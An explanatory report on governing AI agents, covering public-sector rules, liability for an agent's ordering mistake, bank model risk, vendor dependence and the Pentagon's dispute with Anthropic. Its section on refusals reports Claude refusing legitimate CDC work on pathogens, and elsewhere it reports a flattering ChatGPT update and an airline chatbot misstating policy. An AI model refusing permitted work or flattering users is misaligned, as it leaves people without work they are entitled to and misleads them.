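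Under the AI Act, a public body that uses a general-purpose agent to assess benefits can become the system's legal "provider", with the much heavier duties of a manufacturer. The original supplier normally has to hand over documentation and give technical help, but the European Union's amended text removes this duty if the supplier clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The public body could then have to document a model it knows very little about.

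Giving notice of every small choice would be impractical. If an agent makes ten choices in each of 10,000 cases a day, the office would have to explain 100,000 choices. Singapore's framework, a more practical starting point, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, decide which actions need a person's approval, and make named people responsible. The benefits office could assess each permission separately and require the agent to record every fact that affects the amount, such as the man's pay period, which would then appear in his letter. But the framework is voluntary, so he could not complain to a court if the office ignored it.

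In December 2025 OMB told US agencies to avoid language models that promote ideological views, as Government Executive (2025) reported. Although its memo has a different purpose, it might also help with benefits decisions because it requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". For benefits, this would mean that an agent should report an unclear pay period instead of choosing one.

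### Do public bodies comply?

The evidence is thin and mostly older than the current rules. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventories that agencies had to keep under earlier rules. Twenty agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five had given complete information about each use, even though listing a system is much easier than assessing it.

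Outsiders will find the newer duties harder to check. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place. They must document these safeguards and be ready to report to OMB, but they don't have to publish the impact assessments. The European Commission reported in May 2026 that EU countries were still designating the authorities that will enforce the Act, although the deadline was August 2025.

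The most detailed account of how such rules work inside an office comes from Schmitz and colleagues' interviews with six officials in Germany, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipality. Their offices generally had well-established oversight only where a law required it. Only one official described a body with formal authority specifically over AI. Elsewhere, AI projects went through existing units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which could veto a project.

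Units that examine a project only when it starts or changes would struggle to oversee an agent, which may combine data or choose a different tool in any case it handles. The interviews also showed drawbacks of strict approval. Officials described their relationship with compliance units as adversarial, and some scaled back their plans before asking for permission. Projects went better when compliance and technical staff worked in the same team. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend coordinating centrally but moving much of the daily oversight to the departments that do the work.

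The study is small, and all six officials had taken a course on AI in government that the first author coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. They also described the oversight of digital projects in general, not of agents in particular.

*Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 article by an OECD working group, describes a person setting an agent's goal and boundaries instead of directing each step. If that is the person's job, an assessment should examine those boundaries. The article gives its authors' opinions, not the OECD's official position.

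### Are the rules too slow?

Critics argue with good reason that public-sector rules cannot keep up with AI. Greg Barbaccia, the US government's chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House (2025) announcement. The administration responded by replacing separate categories of AI with a single high-impact category and avoiding new layers of approval, according to the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025). Agencies still had a year to introduce the safeguards, about as long as some models remain available. One contracting executive, quoted in FedManager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*, doubted that another memo could solve the problem of such fast-moving technology.

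Slow approval of agents can also harm claimants. If an agent could process a claim correctly in a day, taking six months to approve the agent would make claimants wait longer for decisions, and no impact assessment of the agent would show that harm. The German officials who cut back their plans may have abandoned useful projects along with risky ones.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the slow parts are mostly technical standards, certification and procurement. The duties that matter most to the man are old and simple. The office must tell him which income it used and give him access to someone who can correct it. It can do both without waiting for a standard, and both duties still apply when the model changes. The Federation of American Scientists adds that risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek redress do much to build public trust, without which agencies may struggle to use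 AI at all. Robodebt issued debts quickly, but the refunds and the court case cost far more than a few months of legal review would have.

Critics rightly object to approvals that treat every change as a new project. An agent that drafts letters doesn't need the same procedure as one that stops payments, and an office should be able to replace a model quickly if the new one passes the same tests. But the European postponement shows the danger of delaying protection until the slowest part of the system is ready. Until August 2030, an office in the EU could use an agent to reduce benefits without completing the assessment that the AI Act requires, even though it could do one now.

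## What rules bind companies, and who pays for an agent's mistake?

A company that buys, sells, hires or lends through an agent generally has the same legal duties as one whose staff do the work. Deciding who pays for a mistake is harder, because several companies usually help run the agent and their contracts limit what each can recover from the others.

### A wrong part and a stopped plant

Suppose a maintenance company looks after the pumps at a bottling plant. Its agent reads fault reports, finds the parts needed in a catalogue and orders them. When a pump starts to leak, the agent orders a seal for an older version of that pump. The correct seal takes three more days to arrive, and the plant loses €240,000 in profit. The agent runs on software from a platform supplier, which pays a model vendor for the language model.

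The order is probably binding. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The maintenance company therefore owes the dealer for the wrong seal unless the dealer accepts returns. A buyer can sometimes escape a contract if the seller knew about the mistake, but this is hard to show when software acts for both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. It is unclear how that test would work for an LLM agent, whose developer never wrote a rule for the order.

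The plant's best claim is against the maintenance company, which promised to do the work with reasonable skill and care. A court would ask what a competent firm would have done, such as comparing the pump's serial number with the parts list before ordering. The company can't lower that standard by giving the job to software. Whether it must also pay for lost profit depends on what it could foresee. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late with its broken crankshaft. The court refused to award the mill its lost profit because the carrier had no reason to know that a delay would keep the mill idle. The maintenance company services the plant's pumps every month, so it does have reason to know that a delayed repair could stop the plant.

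The plant has no contract with the platform supplier or the model vendor, so it would have to sue them for negligence. In many countries, negligence law seldom compensates for a purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but nothing for the metal it could not melt while the power was off. The bottling plant's loss is of the second kind, purely financial. If the wrong seal had burst and injured a worker, a claim against the suppliers would be much easier to bring.

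### How contracts divide the loss

Software vendors' standard terms often exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Many also disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and make the customer responsible for checking it. Suppose the maintenance company's contract with the plant caps the company's liability at €150,000. The company pays the platform supplier €40,000 a year, and the supplier pays €6,000 of that to the model vendor. The supplier's and the model vendor's liability is capped at those annual fees. If every claim succeeds up to its cap, the loss is divided as follows.

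| Company | Pays | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling plant | – | €150,000 | €90,000 |
| Maintenance company | €150,000 | €40,000 | €110,000 |
| Platform supplier | €40,000 | €6,000 | €34,000 |
| Model vendor | €6,000 | – | €6,000 |

The maintenance company could even recover nothing if the platform supplier successfully argues that the €150,000 is an indirect loss that its terms exclude. A large customer can negotiate a higher cap. English courts can also strike down unreasonable exclusions in a supplier's standard terms, and many legal systems do not let a supplier exclude liability for deliberate harm.

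The maintenance company also has to show that a supplier broke a promise. It has no claim if its own parts list was out of date, but a good one if the platform's link to the catalogue cut the last character off each part number. If the model misread a photograph of the pump's nameplate, the company has only a weak claim, because the vendor never promised that every reading would be correct. The company will need the agent's log to show which of these happened, and the platform supplier may hold that log.

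### From *Moffatt* to hiring software

The best-known early ruling on a company's responsibility for such software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

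The small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning was conventional. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants to write the same principle into law. Under its model bill for US states, an AI model could not be held legally responsible, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

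Later cases also concern suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when employers used it. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal agent, meaning someone to whom they had delegated a task. In 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. At that point the court had not decided whether the software discriminated. Employers remain responsible for their own hiring, so under the 2024 ruling applicants may be able to sue both the supplier and the employer.

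*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was brought after a teenager's death. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company and against Google, as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no court decided whether the product was defective. Because the case involved a death, it is a poor guide to how courts would treat a purely financial loss, such as a plant's lost profit.

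*Amazon v. Perplexity* involves software closer to an ordering agent. Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf, and Amazon objected to it logging in to customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that it likely needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. An appeals court soon paused the order. If the judge's view prevails, a maintenance company would need to check that its parts dealers allow agents to log in, even when it has an account with them.

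### When pricing agents reach high prices by themselves

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the simulated pricing agents described earlier raised prices without communicating. Under US and EU law, a firm may normally observe its rivals' prices and respond to them, even if customers end up paying more. Using the same pricing software as a competitor does not by itself break the law either. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because their separate contracts with the software company did not restrict how they set prices.

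The legal risk rises when firms share confidential data through pricing software, or when one firm presses another to follow the software's recommendations. California has prohibited such coercion since January 2026. Agents that exchange messages about prices would be harder to classify. A court might treat the messages as an agreement between the agents' owners, even if no manager saw them. A company therefore has good reason to block its pricing agent from contacting competitors' agents.

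### Banks and model risk

Banks answer to supervisors even when no customer sues. On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a statistical or similar method that turns data into estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default.

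Validation checks whether a model performs as expected, normally before the bank first uses it. Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the data. They also compare the model's output with actual outcomes. For example, if a model predicts that about 200 of 10,000 loans will default and 320 do, the bank should find the cause and may have to rebuild the model. The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch, because new products or a changing economy can make a sound model inaccurate.

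The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who did not build the model. They need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get something changed. Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy, though a vendor may withhold its code and data.

The guidance does not formally cover LLM agents, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. American Banker concluded that bankers would have to resolve many of their concerns about agents on their own. Even for the models it does cover, the guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

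Many of the methods would suit agents anyway. A bank could compare an agent's decisions on disputed card payments with those of experienced staff, as it would compare a credit model's predicted defaults with actual defaults. But an agent's validation can go out of date much faster than a credit model's, because the vendor may change the language model at any time.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with the administration's new name for AI. It suggests stronger controls where an agent's failure would do more damage, however sophisticated the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that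 only drafts internal documents. This way of ranking agents is sensible and fits the grades of authority described earlier.

The OCC's supervisory framework creates no binding expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a separate set of questions and risk tiers for their examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A bank can therefore expect detailed questions about its agents, but no rule defines the acceptable answers. In April, the regulators also promised a formal request for information on banks' use of agents (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Such a request does not itself impose any rules (The Daily Record, 2026).

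### Systems that control physical equipment

The agent that ordered the wrong seal worked in an office system. If it could also change the pressure in the pump, a mistake could injure someone within seconds. Engineers call the computers that run such equipment operational technology. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for operators of services such as power and water.

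The agencies advise operators to consider first whether they need AI for the task, and not to use language models for safety decisions. They recommend sending data out of the control network for analysis, so that the AI has no permanent access to that network. The operator stays responsible for safety, and its staff must keep the skills to run the equipment manually. The agencies also want operators to ask equipment suppliers which products contain AI, since a routine update could otherwise add it to a plant.

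Suppose an agent recommends raising a pump's pressure from 6 to 9 bar. An operator has to approve the change, ordinary code rejects any setting above 8 bar, and a mechanical valve releases pressure at 10 bar whatever the software does. The valve matters most because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error. There is no such device for a wrong order, so the maintenance company has to rely on checks and contracts.

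Some infrastructure operators also have binding duties. US power companies must meet reliability standards whatever software they use. In the EU, the AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but the duties for high-risk AI do not start until December 2027.

### What companies do internally

Good internal governance for an agent begins with a register. The OCC's framework describes one that would record what each agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, who may start it, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Each agent would have a named owner, and someone with authority would approve it before launch and after any major change. For the maintenance company, the entry might state that the agent can spend up to €2,000 per order and must refer to a buyer any order for a part that could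 stop production. After a loss, that entry would help the company show that it took reasonable care, but if the software did not enforce the recorded limit, that would hurt the company's case.

Practice can be much less formal. For *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation*, de Souza Santos, Magalhaes and Santos (2026) sent an online questionnaire in January 2026 to 25 managers at a software organisation with about 1,200 employees. Ten replied, and together they ran at least 30 of the organisation's 70 projects. Nine said their teams used language models always or frequently.

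The managers mostly relied on their own judgement to govern this use. One decided questions "on a case by case basis", while another had sorted activities into those where staff could use the models freely and those that needed stricter review. A third manager had not yet needed to decide anything about the models. Several found it harder to track progress when staff did part of the work through individual exchanges with a model. We can't generalise to other companies from ten volunteers at one organisation, and these models mainly helped staff write and test code. But the organisation handled projects in finance and healthcare, where one would expect more formal rules.

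Case-by-case decisions can work well when an experienced manager knows the project. But they leave the company without a list of its agents, so it struggles to find every agent affected when a vendor changes its model. The company also has little evidence to show a court or an insurer.

Insurance may not cover the plant's loss. Business interruption policies usually pay only after physical damage, and the wrong seal caused none. The maintenance company's liability policy is more likely to pay, but some insurers have begun to exclude losses from generative AI. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found that standard policies leave large gaps and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth started from a very low number, since few people used generative AI in 2021. Companies can buy specialist cover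 for AI errors, and they should compare its limits with the cost of a shutdown before giving an agent the power to cause one.

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

The argument for holding the deployer, the company that uses the agent, liable is that it controls the circumstances of the mistake. The maintenance company chose the task, the spending limit and whether a buyer had to approve. It also knew that a wrong seal could stop the plant, which the model vendor could not have known. If the vendor paid for such losses, it would have to charge every customer for the carelessness of a few, and the deployer would have less reason to check the agent's work. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill, follows this logic. VentureBeat reported that doctors, lawyers and other professionals would stay liable for their use of AI, while developers would be protected from lawsuits if they published details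 such as training data, evaluation methods and known failures.

One argument for making the developer pay is that it can fix a fault for all its customers at once. If a model regularly confuses two generations of the same pump, the developer could correct the model once, instead of hundreds of maintenance companies each building a check. The developer also knows most about how the model was trained and tested, while a small customer can't inspect it and has to accept the developer's cap on liability. Under another Future of Life Institute model bill, the developer of a frontier model would count as its manufacturer, and contracts that shift its liability onto other businesses would be void. Courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on how much each contributed to the harm.

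Several proposals in Congress would also increase developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design or a failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A draft called the Trump America AI Act would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

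The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of December 2026, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This could give an injured outsider a claim that does not depend on a contract. It may not help the bottling plant, because ordering the wrong seal was a mistake in a job the agent had been given and may not count as an action "against" anyone. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, complained of a different danger, models that "hack other companies' systems", in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to the same statement, the legislation would also include civil penalties, but these would punish a developer without compensating the plant. Most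 of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different accidents in mind. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim has no contract with anyone involved and the deployer may have done nothing unusual, so the case for developer liability is strong. When an agent makes an ordinary error in its assigned work, it seems fairer for the deployer to pay first and then recover the money from whichever supplier caused the error. But under the usual liability caps, the maintenance company could recover at most €40,000 of the €150,000 it paid, even if the platform supplier was entirely at fault. Raising those caps would help the company more than a new right to sue the model's developer, since the model worked correctly.

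The EU has not settled the question either. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and that some members of the European Parliament want a replacement. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries and damage to private property, even without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so a bottling plant would still depend on its contracts.

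## How does dependence on one AI vendor cause harm?

The usual liability caps also apply when a vendor's service stops, so a customer will recover little of its losses. Those losses depend mainly on whether its work can continue. A customer is dependent on a single vendor if its work cannot continue acceptably when that vendor withdraws or changes its product. An office that could decide its cases by hand for a month is not dependent in this sense, even if it normally uses an agent for every case.

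### Four layers of suppliers

| Layer | What it supplies | Examples | What the benefits office would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | The agent stops, or its output changes |
| Platform | Software that connects models to files and tools | Palantir | The agent cannot open a file, whichever model it uses |
| Cloud | Rented computers | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | Everything hosted there stops, perhaps including the case records |
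| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia, AMD | Higher prices or usage limits |

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that chips were the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Most banks depend on these chips only through their cloud provider, so the chipmaker appears in none of their contracts.

A customer with three models can still depend on one supplier. If the benefits office reaches all three through the same cloud provider, it can keep working when one model vendor fails, but a fault at the cloud provider cuts off all three. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services took down the AI search service Perplexity, which offers its users models from several vendors. A month later, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT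 and Claude at once. Someone who paid for both as a precaution could have lost both because of a company they had no contract with.

Single companies increasingly supply several layers of AI technology. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computers and sells models. The Financial Stability Board found that such suppliers can offer good performance and competitive prices, but may set conditions or prices that discourage customers from using other companies' technology. The board said agents could increase customers' reliance on these suppliers because vendors design agents to connect with many of a customer's other tools.

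### Outages and changed models

On 10 June 2025, a routine update to OpenAI's servers cut many of their processors off from the network, and ChatGPT returned errors for much of the day. An outage like this is easy to notice and usually short. A day's delay would do little harm in most housing allowance cases, as long as the harness can resume or undo the tasks the outage interrupted.

A changed model can do more damage because the agent keeps working. Vendors normally announce retirements in advance, as with the model that Verint had to replace, but not always. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed several older models from ChatGPT. It soon restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface kept access to the older models throughout, so how well customers were protected depended on how they bought the product.

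A model's answers can also get worse while its name stays the same. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. At its peak, one fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. Anthropic later said its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting. A benefits office using Claude would have seen only a few more errors than usual, with no new version to explain them.

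*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) points out that a government that pays per request relies on the vendor for availability and security. Some vendors also sell a dedicated copy of a model, whose version does not change unexpectedly. This costs more than paying per request if the government uses it little, and the government still has to replace the copy when the vendor stops supporting it.

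### Refusal of legitimate work

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, describes the incident. The CDC was using the general commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security users. Claude may have refused because commercial models tend to be cautious about dangerous pathogens, a subject CDC scientists have good reasons to ask about.

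Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution. But the CDC could not solve the problem by itself. In an email quoted in the ruling, Anthropic described the issue as "almost resolved", so the fix evidently took some time.

A refusal can come from the model's training or from a separate safeguard that monitors requests and blocks some of them. A vendor can adjust the safeguard for an approved customer fairly easily, but changing what the model learned in training may require a different model. Vendors have reason to be cautious, because a prompt from a CDC scientist can look identical to one from someone planning an attack. A public body with unusual but legitimate work should therefore test for refusals before it relies on a model.

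### New terms, prices and government orders

A vendor can also change who may use its product. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by companies from places where it does not offer its services, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could lose its agent without changing anything about its own work.

Prices can change just as suddenly. In June 2025 the programming tool Cursor changed its $20 monthly plan from a fixed number of requests to an allowance based on what the models cost to run. Some users quickly exhausted the allowance and received unexpected charges, and the company apologised and offered refunds. Such changes especially affect agents because one task can involve dozens of requests. An office that handles 10,000 cases a day and pays €0.20 in model charges for each would pay an extra €2,000 a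 day if the price doubled.

Sometimes a government ends the service even though the vendor is willing to continue. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon had six months to replace it, but the General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform it provides to other agencies, so agencies that had no part in the dispute lost access.

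The health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only on 2 March, after the order. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products for the government and lacked clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help.

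The US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled them unlawful in August. An agency could therefore have spent a month without its model because of an order that was later ruled unlawful.

Foreign law can also lead a vendor to suspend service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The dispute concerned ordinary office software, but an agent running on Microsoft's cloud would have faced the same risk.

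### Breaches and insolvency

In August 2025 attackers stole digital access keys from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. They used the keys to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. The agent's broad access made it useful but also made its vendor an attractive target. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Drift's owner then took the product offline, so customers lost the agent as well as control of their data.

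A vendor can also run out of money. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft that used AI to help build apps, became insolvent in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. When a vendor becomes insolvent, there may be nobody left to hand over customers' data, whereas a vendor that retires a model usually still has engineers who can help customers move to another one.

### Why an agent is harder to replace than other software

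A new payroll program has to calculate the same tax as the old one from the same written rules, but an agent's rules are partly unwritten. In the student grant example, a new model may interpret "unwilling to pay" more strictly than the old one did, and nobody can transfer the old interpretation to it. Two students in identical circumstances could then get different decisions because one applied a week later.

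The new model will also make different mistakes, which the old tests and the officials' checking habits may miss. Staff may also no longer be able to do the work themselves. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Still, offices that plan to go back to working by hand in an emergency may find that their staff do the work less well than before.

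### What a switch costs

Switching cost has five main parts, shown below with invented figures for a benefits office that handles 500 cases a day. Twenty officials share the job of checking the agent's proposals, alongside other duties.

| Part | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Two engineers adapt prompts, tools and formats for six weeks (450 hours at €80) | €36,000 |
| Retesting | Officials prepare new cases and examine failures for two weeks (200 hours at €36) | €7,200 |
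| Security approval | An outside firm assesses the new system for four weeks | €20,000 |
| Retraining | 20 officials attend a four-hour course (80 hours at €36) | €2,880 |
| Reduced performance | For 60 working days, 1.5% of decisions are wrong instead of 1% (150 more errors at €400) | €60,000 |
| Total | | €126,080 |

Almost half of the total comes from extra errors, which won't appear on any supplier's invoice. The security estimate could also be far too low for sensitive work. According to the court, Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects took 18 months, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it.

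These figures assume that the old agent keeps running during the 12 weeks of preparation. If the agent disappears overnight, officials must decide cases by hand, at perhaps 20 minutes each instead of the three minutes it takes to check a proposal. That requires 142 extra hours a day, or €306,000 over 60 working days, well over twice the cost of the switch. The office does not have enough staff for this, because 500 cases would take 167 hours a day and its 20 officials work only 150 in total. If they spent only the usual 25 hours a day on cases, they would decide 75 a day, and the backlog would reach 25,500 by the time the new agent was ready. Advance notice can therefore matter more than how easily the software connects to another model.

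### One error in many organisations

When many organisations use one model, a single fault can reach all of them on the same day. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Once somebody has noticed a fault, sharing a model is an advantage for these organisations, because they can all receive the correction together.

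A shared model also concentrates errors on the same people. Suppose a housing office, a child benefit agency and a tax office each misjudge 1% of incomes. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misjudge the same person in one case in a million (0.01³). If all three use a model that misreads the same kind of payslip, they could all misjudge as many as one person in a hundred. Each agency's own error rate is still 1%, so none of them would see anything unusual in its statistics. Comparing their records would not reveal the error either, since all three would contain the same wrong figure.

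Real systems fall between these extremes. Organisations that use the same model give it different instructions and tools, which changes some of its mistakes. But even different models often agree when they are wrong, as Kim and colleagues found in the research described earlier. Using another vendor therefore reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

In finance, widespread use of similar models and training data could lead many firms to buy or sell at the same moment, according to *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Authorities interviewed by the Financial Stability Board had difficulty separating AI's part in correlated markets from other causes, so the risk is still mostly theoretical.

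### What financial authorities have found

Financial authorities have some of the best data on AI suppliers because they already monitor the companies that banks and insurers rely on. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that outside suppliers had implemented a third of firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers (up from 18% in 2022) and 33% of the data providers.

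These percentages count how often firms named a supplier, so they do not measure how much firms spend on that supplier or how much important work depends on it. Of the uses that outside suppliers had implemented, firms rated only about 16% as highly material. The survey covers all kinds of AI and predates most use of agents. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England promised a new edition of the survey in 2026.

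Supervisors know much less about what would happen if an AI supplier failed than about which suppliers firms use. The Financial Stability Board found that many authorities ask firms which AI suppliers they use, but it saw little evidence that authorities examine in depth whether firms could replace those suppliers. Fewer than half of the authorities it surveyed collected monitoring data every year. Small firms may be the most exposed, since Swiss surveys found that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for AI.

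Authorities have become more concerned since then. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate major AI and cloud companies as "Critical Third Parties", which would give financial regulators direct powers over them (reported by the trade publication PYMNTS). In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The board released 12 recommended practices in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The June draft of these practices covered managing concentration and planning for business continuity, but did not set an international standard (Linklaters, *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*).

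### The case for one vendor

Many organisations choose one vendor for good reasons. Each additional vendor needs its own contract, security review and access to sensitive files, and gives attackers another company to break into. The Financial Stability Board warns that relying on too many suppliers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage, and notes that well-resourced suppliers can improve a firm's security and resilience. A small benefits office is unlikely to run its own servers more reliably than a large cloud company.

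Using one vendor also allows closer integration. Engineers can fit the prompts and tools to one model and use features that its competitors lack. If this reduces errors from 1.5% to 1%, an office with 500 cases a day avoids about 625 errors in a year of 250 working days. The office would be certain to get this benefit every year, whereas the vendor may never fail.

Finally, staff learn a model's faults. Officials who know that it misreads four-weekly pay can check for that, and a familiar fault may be safer than an unfamiliar one in a slightly better model. But this knowledge is useful only while the model is available, and some vendors retire models after about a year. An office with one vendor will still have to retest its agent and retrain its officials regularly, though it can usually plan when.

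The argument for one vendor is strongest when work can wait or staff can still do it by hand. An agent that drafts internal reports could be unavailable for a month without much harm. But if an agent calculates payments that people need for that week's rent, the office has to weigh the 625 errors it avoids each year against a backlog that would grow by 425 cases a day while the agent was unavailable.

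## What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude?

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude from its classified systems after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the model's use. The dispute led to two federal court rulings with opposite results. The court records describe in detail what a vendor can control once its model is inside a customer's systems. Much less is public about how well the replacement went.

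### From agreement to blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the version for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

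Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and fire without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to include an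 "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

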